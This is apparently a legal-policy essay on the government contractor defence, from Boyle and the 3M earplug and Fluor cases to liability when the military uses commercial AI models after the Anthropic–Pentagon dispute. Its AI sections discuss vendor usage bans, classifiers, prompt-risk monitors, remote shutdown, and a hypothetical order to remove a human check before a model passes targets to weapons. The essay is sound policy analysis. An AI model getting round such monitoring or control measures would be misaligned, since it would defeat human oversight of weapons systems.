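3M relied on the contractor defence, arguing that it had worked closely with the military to design the earplug, according to the Star Tribune's *Judge rules against key 3M defense in earplug lawsuit* (2020). The company said, for example, that the plug was short because an army official wanted it to fit into a standard carrying case.

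On 24 July 2020, Judge Casey Rodgers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida rejected the defence for every case in *In re 3M Combat Arms Earplug Products Liability Litigation*, finding 3M's evidence legally insufficient. Seeger Weiss, a law firm for the plaintiffs, quotes her finding that the army had neither designed the earplug nor approved specifications for it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Says I Can't Hear You to 3M Company's Efforts* stresses that 3M had no design contract with the government. Even if 3M followed an official's suggestion about the earplug's length, that did not make the design the government's.

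3M might have failed the third condition anyway. The Justice Department had accused the company of knowing, and not telling the military, that the plug was too short for some ears and could work loose without the wearer noticing. 3M paid $9.1 million in 2018 to settle those allegations, without admitting liability.

Without the defence, 3M lost ten of the 16 cases that went to trial. In August 2023 it agreed to pay about $6 billion to settle the litigation, again without admitting liability. The soldiers' suits cost the company roughly 660 times as much as the government's own claim. Rodgers' ruling was only one reason the settlement was so large. There were also about a quarter of a million claims, and a bankruptcy judge had refused to let Aearo use bankruptcy to contain them. 3M had appealed against Rodgers' ruling but settled before the appeals court decided the appeal.

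### The airliner and the Aegis system

On 3 July 1988, six days after the *Boyle* decision, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter. Relatives of some of the victims sued the government and the makers of Aegis, the ship's system for tracking aircraft and directing missiles.

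The Ninth Circuit dismissed the whole case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The "combatant activities" exception protected the government because the court considered the naval conflict in the Gulf a time of war, even though Congress had not declared war. The court extended similar protection to the manufacturers. It reasoned that a military at war owes no duty of reasonable care to the people it directs force against, and that holding the manufacturers liable would indirectly create such a duty.

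The court did not apply *Boyle*'s three conditions. Its reasoning seems to protect the manufacturers regardless of whether the navy had approved the relevant part of Aegis or whether they had disclosed its faults. This protection is much broader than Scalia's and gives a manufacturer no reason to disclose anything. The relatives might also have lost under *Boyle* or ordinary negligence law, since the navy's investigation concluded that Aegis had worked properly and that the crew had misread the information it provided.

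Other courts later extended similar protection to companies providing services in war zones. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia blocked suits by Iraqis who said contractors had taken part in abusing them at Abu Ghraib prison. Judge Merrick Garland dissented because nobody had shown that the government required or authorised the alleged abuse. Another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, adopted a similar rule in 2014 in a case about contractors who burned waste near troops in Iraq and Afghanistan.

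### The bomber at Bagram

Ahmad Nayeb worked at Bagram Airfield, then the largest American base in Afghanistan, for a subcontractor of Fluor. The military wanted contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible, to help the local economy and stabilise the country. It interviewed Nayeb, learned that he had once been involved with the Taliban, and cleared him to work there anyway.

Base rules required Fluor to escort workers like Nayeb everywhere except their work sites and to keep them in constant view. The army later found that Fluor had not done so. Nayeb slept on the job and left his work area without permission, but Fluor did not discipline him adequately. He borrowed tools he did not need and used them to build a bomb on the base. Fluor did not escort him to the gate at the end of his shift. Another Afghan employee was supposed to sign him out instead.

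On Veterans Day in 2016 Nayeb walked around the base undetected for nearly an hour, then headed towards a five-kilometre race. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, stopped to question him, Nayeb blew himself up. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17. Hencely suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries that left him permanently disabled. The army concluded that he had probably prevented a much worse attack, and that Fluor's complacency was the main contributing cause.

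*Feres* prevented Hencely from suing the army, so in 2019 he sued Fluor under South Carolina law for negligence in supervising Nayeb, giving him tools and keeping him employed. The trial court and the Fourth Circuit ruled for Fluor. Under the Fourth Circuit's rule, federal law blocks a tort claim in wartime if the contractor was part of combatant activities under military command, even if the contractor disobeyed military instructions.

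### Six justices to three

On 22 April 2026, the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* to let the suit continue. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for an unusual majority of three conservatives and the court's three liberals.

Thomas first looked for a federal law that blocked the suit and found none. The "combatant activities" exception applies to claims against the government and does not mention contractors. He added that Congress knows how to protect contractors when it wants to, and has done so for companies that took part in atomic weapons testing.

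He then turned to *Boyle*, which he said protects a contractor when the government directed it to do what the plaintiff is complaining about. The army had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but had not told it to let Nayeb walk around alone or borrow tools for no reason. If the army's findings were right, Fluor had disobeyed its instructions. Supervising him would have complied with both South Carolina law and the contract. Quoting Garland's dissent in *Saleh*, Thomas compared the contract to Scalia's air conditioner rather than the helicopter.

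Thomas held that even if the federal interest in running a war can override state law, it does so only when the contractor's conduct can reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision. He took this test from a 2021 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit.

Fluor and the Trump administration also argued that the Constitution blocks these suits because it gives the power to wage war to the federal government alone. Thomas answered with an 1804 case in which a navy captain had to pay the owner of a Danish ship he had seized under orders that exceeded the president's authority. He also wrote that contractors should not have been surprised, because the Defense Department had warned them in 2008 that they could be held responsible for their employees' negligence.

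Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who as an appeals judge had been in the *Saleh* majority. Alito considered Hencely's claims inseparable from the military's decision to accept the risk of hiring Afghans. Fluor had said it would blame the military at trial, so a jury might have to judge whether commanders were right to clear a former Taliban member. Before that, lawyers might question officers and demand sensitive documents. Fluor might also have to pay for the military's mistakes, because under South Carolina law it could owe all the compensatory damages even if both were at fault. The court might even have to apply Afghan law as it stood in 2016, because the injury happened in Afghanistan.

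Alito is probably right about what the trial would cover. Hencely may want to talk only about escorts and tools, but Fluor has good reason to talk about who let Nayeb onto the base. But Alito's solution, blocking the whole suit, goes further than the problem requires. Judges can already exclude some secret evidence, although Alito points out that the government treats its privilege to withhold such evidence as a last resort. Blocking the suit would also protect a contractor that, by the army's own account, had ignored the army's rules, and it is hard to see how that helps commanders who want contractors to follow them.

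Thomas noted that even the dissenters did not defend the Fourth Circuit's rule. The Supreme Court did not find Fluor negligent. It accepted the army's account for the purposes of the appeal and sent the case back, so Hencely still has to prove his claims.

### What is left of the earlier rulings

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) concludes that *Hencely* overrides the tests that the Third, Fourth and District of Columbia Circuits had used. Contractors can no longer rely on *Saleh* merely because the military was in command.

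*Koohi*'s status is less certain. The decision to fire on Flight 655 was plainly the military's own, which fits Thomas's test, and the idea that a military owes no duty of care to its targets may also survive. But a claim that Aegis had a design fault concerns the manufacturers' work, not the order to fire. A court might now return to *Boyle*'s conditions and ask whether the navy had approved that part of the design and knew about its dangers.

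*Boyle* still stands. Lawyers at Miller & Chevalier, a firm that represents contractors, argue in *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* that Thomas misdescribed it, because *Boyle* also protects a contractor when the government reviewed and approved plans it did not dictate. That is a fair reading of Scalia's opinion, which expressly covers designs that contractors developed. But Thomas repeated the three conditions without rejecting any of them, so a manufacturer whose design the government has seriously reviewed probably has about the same protection as before. A company that provides services has more to worry about, because officials rarely approve in advance how it will supervise each worker.

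A second ruling in 2026 made the defence less valuable during a lawsuit. GEO Group, which runs private immigration detention centres, faced claims that it had forced detainees at a centre in Colorado to work. It relied on *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction* (1940), which protects contractors from liability for work the government validly authorised. In *Yearsley*, a company had built dikes on the Missouri River for the government and washed away part of somebody's land. The trial judge ruled that *Yearsley* did not protect GEO, and GEO wanted to appeal immediately.

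In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided on 25 February 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously refused to let contractors appeal immediately when a trial court rejects their *Yearsley* defence. Justice Elena Kagan held that *Yearsley* gives a contractor a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued (Manfredi 2026, *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor "Immunity" Are Not Immediately Appealable*). A contractor that loses on this defence before trial must therefore normally finish the case before it can appeal, and many companies would rather settle. The same reasoning probably applies to the defence in *Boyle*.

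### What the defence encourages

A contractor that wants this protection should tell the government in writing about the dangers it knows of, get officials to approve a precise design, and follow that design exactly. The defence gives little protection for choices the contractor made on its own. If the contract does not mention a safety feature, a jury can hold the contractor liable for leaving it out, as it could the air-conditioner manufacturer.

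A bare use restriction is therefore nearly useless as a basis for the defence. Telling the government not to use a product for some purpose does not show that the government approved the design. The restriction also may not count as a warning under the third condition unless it explains the danger. "Not for use in crowded areas" is an instruction, like Tesla's dashboard messages, whereas test results showing how often the product fails in crowds give the buyer information it can act on.

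Contractors can still treat approval as a formality. Miller & Chevalier advises them to adopt contracting processes that produce evidence that the government approved how they carry out its policies. The paperwork makes a base safer if an officer reviews the contractor's plan for escorting workers and finds a gap, but it mainly helps the contractor in court if the officer signs 200 pages unread. Judges who follow *Trevino* can distinguish these cases only if the records show what the officer reviewed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*, contractors will now need to connect the conduct at issue closely to a specific federal policy.

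Contractors reply that exposure to lawsuits will hurt the military. Miller & Chevalier expects higher costs for taxpayers and suggests that companies consider turning down work they find too risky. Companies that accept such work can buy more insurance and try to add the premiums to the contract price. For unusually hazardous work, they can ask the government for an indemnity under Public Law 85-804, the kind of explicit promise that the makers of Agent Orange lacked. In *Hencely*, retired officers warned that a contractor afraid of a jury might hesitate to do what commanders need.

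Some of this is likely, but the firm doesn't estimate how much prices would rise. Higher prices could also bring the government better supervision, because careful contractors can underbid careless ones if they pay less for insurance. That works less well in a war zone, where even a careful contractor may face a suicide bomber and insurers may charge every contractor heavily. The concern about disobedience is weaker, because *Boyle* and *Yearsley* still protect a contractor that follows valid government orders.

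Brennan wrote in 1988 that if contractors really pass on all their legal costs to the government, as the price argument assumes, the threat of a lawsuit should barely affect how they behave. Contractors probably pass on only some of these costs. A contractor with a fixed price and strong competitors has to absorb much of an unexpected judgment, whereas one that the government cannot replace can charge more next time.

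Congress could settle much of this by statute, either by restoring the broad wartime protection or by limiting the defence to contractors that obeyed specific orders. Until then, a supplier's protection depends largely on how much the government specified, and the government specifies very little in an any-lawful-use clause, the kind of term at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

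## Who is liable when the military uses a commercial AI model

In a memo dated 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), told Pentagon leaders to use AI models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Department of War, 2026). An any-lawful-use clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, and the vendor cannot add its own limits.

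Anthropic already supplied the Pentagon under an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then agreed to drop most of its restrictions for military users but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each ban in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He objected to mass surveillance mainly on principle. He pointed out that officials can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly because he thought today's models were too unreliable to run them, though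 he thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would either use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the bans or label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation.

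Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief that Hegseth had made two designations under different statutes, so the company had to challenge them in different courts. It won the first case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the first statute's definition of a risk, which requires an "adversary". She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

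Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the second statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to do so.

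Neither court considered who would have to pay if a military use of Claude injured somebody.

### The government's case against vendors' limits

Hegseth argued that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and that those decisions belong to the president and the American people. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) turned a similar view into policy in June. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also try to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for ensuring that AI is used lawfully.

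The government also had practical worries. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. No commander would want to wait for that call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

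These arguments are strong against a supplier that wants a say in individual operations. Amodei denied wanting one, writing in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the bans concerned broad areas of use. The arguments are weaker against two limits that the buyer knows in advance and can avoid by buying elsewhere.

"Lawful" is also a low standard for a product. A model that often mistakes one kind of vehicle for another could be defective even though the law may well allow an army to rely on it. An any-lawful-use clause stops the vendor from forbidding that use but does not settle who pays when it goes wrong.

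Civilian agencies may get similar terms. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of All Lawful Use* quotes draft purchasing rules under which suppliers would grant the government an "irrevocable" licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". If the licence really is irrevocable, a vendor that discovers a dangerous use might be unable to withdraw its model.

### OpenAI's agreement

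OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

The contract wording OpenAI published is narrower. It allows "all lawful purposes" and stops the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract fixes those rules as they stood when it signed. But the clause on human control gives no date, and the only Pentagon policy the published text cites by date is Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons. The White House ordered an update of that directive in June. If the new version requires less human control, OpenAI and the Pentagon could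 disagree about which version applies.

The parties tightened the surveillance clause on 2 March by adding a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased personal data. The ban covers much of the gap in the law that Amodei had described.

OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards. It runs the model on cloud servers with its own classifiers, and staff with security clearances work alongside the government. OpenAI says this arrangement makes fully autonomous weapons impossible because they would need a model running on the weapon itself. That requirement is plausible for a drone whose radio link an enemy can jam, but less so for a weapon with a reliable connection.

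Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security customers. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's two bans were purely contractual. The company could not see the military's prompts or shut down a model after delivery. A monitor scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores.

If its safeguards work as described, OpenAI's agreement therefore does better on the checks for barriers and monitoring, but Anthropic's written bans went further beyond existing law. The Pentagon fought to remove those bans, which suggests it took them seriously, although Amodei wrote that, as far as he knew, they had not slowed the military's use of Claude.

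OpenAI's safeguards may also conflict with the government's policy, since a classifier that can refuse a request is arguably a way to block use of the system. Lawfare argued that even the January memo covered technical guardrails as well as contract terms. The agreement may avoid the problem if the Pentagon has approved the classifiers, but the published excerpts don't settle this.

### Did liability drive either company?

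Neither Amodei's February statement nor OpenAI's announcement mentions liability. This is only weak evidence that liability didn't motivate their restrictions, because a lawyer would advise any company against describing a safety rule as protection from lawsuits. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would not "knowingly provide a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk", which could reflect concern for those people, fear of being sued, or both.

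Anthropic's behaviour doesn't fit well with the idea that its restrictions are mainly a defence against liability. The surveillance ban protects it from few lawsuits, since people rarely find out that the government is watching them. A company worried mainly about lawsuits could have offered to drop the weapons ban in exchange for a government promise to cover any judgment, but nothing in the public account of the negotiations suggests that Anthropic did. Keeping the bans also put revenue at risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

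Some evidence bears on whether the companies were protecting their reputations. Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its own public relations. In a leaked message to employees, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he later apologised for the tone and said the message did not reflect his considered views. OpenAI said it wanted to support the military and calm the dispute, and it also gained business while the government was expelling a rival from the market. OpenAI added the surveillance wording within days of announcing the deal, which looks more like a response to public criticism than to legal risk.

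The evidence therefore best supports the reasons Anthropic gave for its position, reliability and its values. OpenAI's motives are harder to judge, but there is no public evidence that liability was among them.

### Who could sue

No court appears to have applied the government contractor defence to a military AI model, so this analysis is based on *Boyle* and *Hencely*. The possible plaintiffs face different obstacles.

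| Injured person | Suing the government | Suing the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| US soldier | *Feres* bars the suit | Possible under state law, unless the contractor defence applies |
| US resident under surveillance | Hard to prove, and the government can withhold secrets | Mainly privacy claims, since product-liability law normally requires physical injury or property damage |
| Civilian abroad | Congress excluded injuries in foreign countries and wartime combat | Possible in principle, but *Koohi* may still protect the vendor, and foreign law may apply |

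The soldier has the clearest route to a claim, though not an easy one. Before *Hencely*, WJLTA's *Has the law of products liability kept up* (2025) complained that courts had largely expanded the contractor defence since 1988 and that the defence blocked suits by the service members the equipment was meant to help.

### The military breaks the vendor's limit

Suppose an AI vendor's contract forbids the military from letting the model choose targets without human approval. A unit does so anyway, the model misidentifies an American vehicle as an enemy one, and a wounded soldier sues the vendor.

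If the Pentagon bought a standard model, the vendor would probably fail *Boyle*'s first condition, that the government approved the product's specifications, just as the seller of Scalia's off-the-shelf helicopter would. The vendor's ban would not change that. Claude Gov is a harder case because the Pentagon tested each model before approving it. But such tests measure how a model responds to sample prompts, and nobody can specify what each of its weights should do. A court would have to decide whether approving test results counts as approving specifications.

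Without a specification, the vendor cannot meet the second condition either, because the model has nothing to conform to. The third condition depends on what the vendor told the government. Besides stating its bans, Anthropic explained to Michael by email that its training and testing had led it to consider Claude unsafe for these uses. A vendor that sent such emails would probably meet the third condition if they described the failures in enough detail.

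*Hencely* helps this vendor more than *Boyle* does. In *Hencely*, the army had accused the contractor, Fluor, of ignoring its instructions, whereas here the military ignored the vendor's instructions. Letting the model choose targets falls under what the US Supreme Court called the "military's own conduct or decision". But a claim that the model was badly designed would still concern the vendor's work.

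The vendor might not need a federal defence. It could argue under ordinary tort law that a well-informed buyer broke the chain of causation by ignoring an explicit limit. The soldier would answer that the vendor should have expected the misuse, especially if the Pentagon had spent months demanding permission for it. He would also ask why the vendor had not blocked it. A company that runs the model on its own servers, as OpenAI does, would find that harder to answer than one that hands over a model it can no longer monitor or switch off. The vendor with the better means of enforcing its limit is therefore more exposed if it fails to use them.

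### The vendor warns, then accepts any lawful use

Suppose the vendor tells the Pentagon in writing that its model often misidentifies vehicles at night, and then signs a clause allowing any lawful use. The military uses the model at night, and a soldier is hurt.

The warning satisfies the third condition for this flaw, but not for others the vendor knew about and left out. The clause doesn't help satisfy the first two conditions. It specifies even less than the air conditioner order in Scalia's example, which at least stated a cooling capacity. The vendor could have improved the model's night vision without breaking the contract, so state law and the contract don't conflict.

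In a war-zone suit under *Hencely*, the vendor would argue that the government authorised night-time use after reading the warning. The soldier would argue that he is suing over the design, and that the Pentagon never asked for a model that performs poorly in the dark. According to Bloomberg Law, plaintiffs after the ruling must show a gap between what the government wanted and what the company did. A vague clause makes it easier to dispute what the government wanted.

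If the federal defence fails, the warning could help either side. It shows that the vendor told an expert buyer about the flaw, which can defeat a failure-to-warn claim in many states. The soldier's lawyer would also use it to prove to the jury that the vendor knew about the flaw and sold the model anyway.

The vendor would be much safer from liability if an officer reviewed its test results and approved that version of the model for night-time targeting. The January memo makes such a review less likely. In it, Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A vendor could quote that sentence to show that the government accepted some risk, but it is far too general to count as approval of a particular flaw.

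A US resident could be hurt in the same way if, for example, a civilian agency's model wrongly identified him as a dangerous fugitive and officers injured him during the arrest. The vendor might then have no contractor defence, because courts disagree about whether *Boyle* extends beyond military equipment. The Ninth Circuit has refused to extend it, while the Third Circuit has applied the defence to an ambulance manufacturer.

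### The government orders a safeguard removed

In the third case, the model will not pass a target to a weapon until a human confirms it. The vendor reports how often the model makes mistakes without this check. A Pentagon official reads the report and orders the vendor to remove the check. The vendor does so and changes nothing else.

The vendor probably meets all three conditions, because the official approved a precise change, the product conformed to it, and the vendor disclosed the danger. State law might require the check while the contract forbids it, the kind of conflict that protected the maker of David Boyle's helicopter. *Hencely* also supports the vendor's defense, because the vendor did what the government told it to do.

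A soldier hurt because the check was missing would then probably lose a suit against the vendor, and *Feres* would bar him from suing the government, so he would be left with his military benefits. A foreign family bombed by mistake would be worse off, since it has no right to those benefits and would depend on whatever the military chose to pay.

The protection covers claims about the missing check but not, for instance, claims about a software fault that sent the weapon to the wrong coordinates. It also requires a specific order. A general demand for models free from usage policy constraints does not specify which safeguard to remove, so a vendor that guesses would be making its own design choice.

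The June memorandum could lead to some specific orders. If a contract forbids the vendor from keeping any means of shutting the system down remotely, and officials understood the danger, the vendor has a good defence against a claim that it should have shut down a malfunctioning weapon.

### Immunity, indemnity and the SAFETY Act

Three statutes could protect a vendor where *Boyle* does not.

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of other work. A company is not liable for damages that result "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. One of the Agent Orange manufacturers cited this provision when it asked the government for reimbursement.

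If Hegseth had carried out his threat to use the act, Anthropic might have been better protected from lawsuits than if it had agreed voluntarily. But the extent of the immunity is uncertain. Its best-known use was in a 1976 case involving an airline whose planes were delivered late because the manufacturer gave priority to military orders for the Vietnam War. A court might hesitate to apply the same provision to an injured person who was not a customer. It is also untested whether the act allows the government to make a company remove safeguards from a model.

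**Public Law 85-804**, passed in 1958, lets agencies promise to cover a defence contractor's losses from "unusually hazardous" risks that its insurance does not cover. A senior official must approve the promise, and the contract must define the risk. The standard clause excludes losses caused by wilful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's top managers. Unlike the contractor defence, an indemnity leaves the victim's claim intact, but taxpayers pay for it. A detailed warning about unreliable targeting would support a vendor's request for an indemnity because it documents the hazard. Neither Anthropic's statements nor OpenAI's announcement mentions such an indemnity.

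The SAFETY Act of 2002 protects sellers of anti-terrorism technology that the Department of Homeland Security has approved. After a terrorist attack, it bars punitive damages and limits the seller's liability to an amount of insurance set in advance. For products that pass a further review, courts must presume that the contractor defence applies unless the seller obtained its approval through fraud or wilful misconduct. MGM Resorts invoked the act after the 2017 Las Vegas mass shooting because it had hired an approved security firm, but it settled for up to $800 million before any court decided whether the act applied. An AI system that looks for explosives in luggage might qualify. The act would not protect a seller when the military's own weapon hits the wrong vehicle, because that is not terrorism.

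### Holding to the limit or recording an objection

A vendor that loses a contract for refusing to drop its use restriction avoids liability for later military uses because it no longer supplies the model. Liability law gives it no other benefit and does not replace the lost revenue. Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the government's demands or risk being designated a security threat. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's similar complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

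A vendor that objects and then signs a general any-lawful-use clause keeps the revenue but gets less legal protection than it may expect. Its objection is evidence that it knew about the danger, but the vendor still lacks the precise approval that *Boyle* requires. Its lawyers should want the government to order a specific change or provide an indemnity. The contractor defence therefore best protects a vendor that discloses a danger in detail and then removes a safeguard on explicit orders.

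That result is defensible if the official who gives the order understands the warning. Elected leaders and their appointees are supposed to make these decisions, and a vendor that hides a flaw to win a contract is worse for soldiers than one that reports it and obeys. But the vendor faces few of the consequences if the official is wrong, and it has no legal reason to keep arguing once it has a signed order. The written objection benefits soldiers and civilians only if it changes the official's mind.

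## Laws that gave employers and internet providers a defence for having a policy

Two other defences in US law give companies a reason to write a policy, much as the contractor defence gives a supplier a reason to get an official's signature. One protects employers whose supervisors harass their staff, and the other protects internet companies whose customers pirate music and films. Both date from 1998, so there has been time to see whether companies that want the defence also prevent the harm.

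### The employer's defence

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by sex, and the Supreme Court has counted sexual harassment at work as discrimination since 1986. In June 1998 it decided two cases about when an employer must pay for harassment by a supervisor. Beth Ann Faragher had been a lifeguard for the city of Boca Raton, Florida, where two supervisors harassed her. Kimberly Ellerth had worked in sales at the textile company Burlington Industries and had not used its complaint procedure.

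The court made employers vicariously liable for this kind of harassment, so the victim does not have to prove that the company itself was careless. But under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burlington Industries, Inc. v. Ellerth*, an employer can escape liability or reduce the damages by proving both of these things:

1. it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and to correct it promptly;
2. the employee unreasonably failed to use the employer's complaint procedure, or to avoid the harm in some other way.

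The employer loses this defence if the harassment ended in the supervisor firing the victim, demoting her or moving her to a worse job. The justices wanted employers to set up complaint procedures and employees to complain before the harassment became severe.

"Reasonable care" sounds like a test of what the employer did, and the U.S. Supreme Court applied it that way in *Faragher v. Boca Raton*. The city had a harassment policy but never gave it to its beach staff, and largely for that reason the Court concluded that the city could not use the defence. Justice Thomas, dissenting, objected to holding the city liable merely because it had not circulated the policy.

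### Judges who looked no further than the policy

Other employers have won with policies that did little for the victim. *The Privatization of Sexual Harassment Adjudication and the Eclipse of Civil Rights* (Ryb, 2026) describes the case of Tristana Hunt, who worked nights at a Wal-Mart in Illinois. After another employee complained about an assistant manager there, Wal-Mart gave him two written warnings and moved him to the night shift, where he harassed Hunt for months. When Hunt reported him, the store manager interviewed only her and the assistant manager, let them keep working together during the investigation, and found her complaint unsubstantiated. Under Wal-Mart's policy, the store manager should have considered earlier allegations, but he did not.

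Some of these details come from Hunt's court filings. A federal appeals court nevertheless ruled for Wal-Mart in 2019 without a trial, citing the company's policy and prompt investigation. It also held that Hunt had been unreasonable in waiting four months to complain, although she had feared that the assistant manager would retaliate. Ryb found at least ten cases in 2024 in which employers won before trial with the same defence. Nobody has comprehensive figures on how often the defence fails, so these wins do not give a success rate.

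Sociologists call it symbolic compliance when a company adopts rules, offices and procedures that signal respect for a law but do little to achieve its aims. A defensive use restriction is much the same thing. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, argued that such structures spread among companies first and then shape what judges think the law requires. They tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere existence of procedures.

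Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same opinions to study which side won. Trained law students had recorded how each judge treated 45 kinds of workplace structure, such as grievance procedures and employee handbooks. They coded a judge as deferring to a structure if the judge treated it as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, either without checking whether it was adequate or despite strong evidence that it was not. In one New York case, the employer's policy told a woman to report harassment first to her supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The judge acknowledged the problem but wrote that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

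Deference occurred in 20 to 30% of trial court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts it rose from nothing before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Each structure that a judge deferred to cut the worker's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds. For a worker who would otherwise have had a 43% chance, the average in the sample, the new odds are

(0.43 ÷ 0.57) × e^(−1.10) ≈ 0.25

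which is a 20% chance. If the judge had examined the structure and found it adequate, the same calculation gives 19%. An employer therefore gained almost as much from a procedure nobody examined as from one that passed inspection.

The study cannot prove that deference caused these losses. A judge who has already decided for the employer may cite its grievance procedure to support the decision, and some employers with procedures may have treated the worker fairly. Krieger and colleagues reply that the link held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and that it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour workers. These findings make political bias an unlikely explanation, but they do not show which employers had discriminated.

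The sample also ends only a year after *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, so it mostly shows how judges behaved before the defence existed. Deference was even more common in cases about intentional discrimination than in harassment cases. Judges evidently gave employers credit for having procedures when no rule required it, and a judge in an ordinary negligence case might likewise give an AI developer unearned credit for its usage policy.

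### Cosmetic compliance

Laws in fields from securities to health care reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, written in 2003 after the Enron accounting scandal, the law professor Krawiec argued that companies can easily copy the outward signs of a good programme, while courts struggle to tell whether one works, especially after something has gone wrong. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore adopt a code of conduct and some training, carry on as before and pay less if it is caught.

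In her account, honest companies lose too. Even a well-run company will have an occasional violation, and the law treats the company harshly if it lacks the usual programme, so it has to pay for training and paperwork that may add nothing to what it already does.

Krawiec wrote that most managers were no doubt committed to preventing violations and might use their compliance programmes for that purpose. She objected that the law gave large rewards for these programmes with little evidence that they worked.

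### Which harassment programmes helped

Surveys of US federal workers gave an early reason to doubt that training reduces harassment. In 1980, when harassment training was almost unknown, 42% of women said they had experienced at least one of six kinds of harassment in the previous two years. By 1987 three-quarters of federal workers had taken training, and the figure was still 42%. In 1994 it was 44%. Training may have made women more likely to recognise harassment, which would hide some progress, although the survey questions named specific acts to limit this problem.

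Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, looked for an outcome that depends less on what people are willing to report. Harassment often drives women to quit, so they reasoned that a programme that reduces it should leave a company with more women managers. They asked 805 private employers when they had introduced each programme, and matched the answers with the workforce figures that larger employers must give the government each year. Using data from 1971 to 2002, they compared each workplace with itself before and after a programme began, adjusting for its other personnel policies and for state and industry trends.

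The results differed sharply by programme. The table uses the percentages that Dobbin and Kalev published for a general audience in *Why Sexual Harassment Programs Backfire* (2020).

| Programme | How it works | Change in women managers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training for managers | Teaches them to spot early signs of harassment and intervene | White women up more than 6%; African American and Asian American women up 5% |
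| Training for all employees | Lists forbidden behaviour and how to complain | White women down more than 5%; no clear change in other groups |
| Grievance procedure | Investigates formal complaints | Where women managers were scarcest, African American women down 14%, Latina and Asian American women down 10% |

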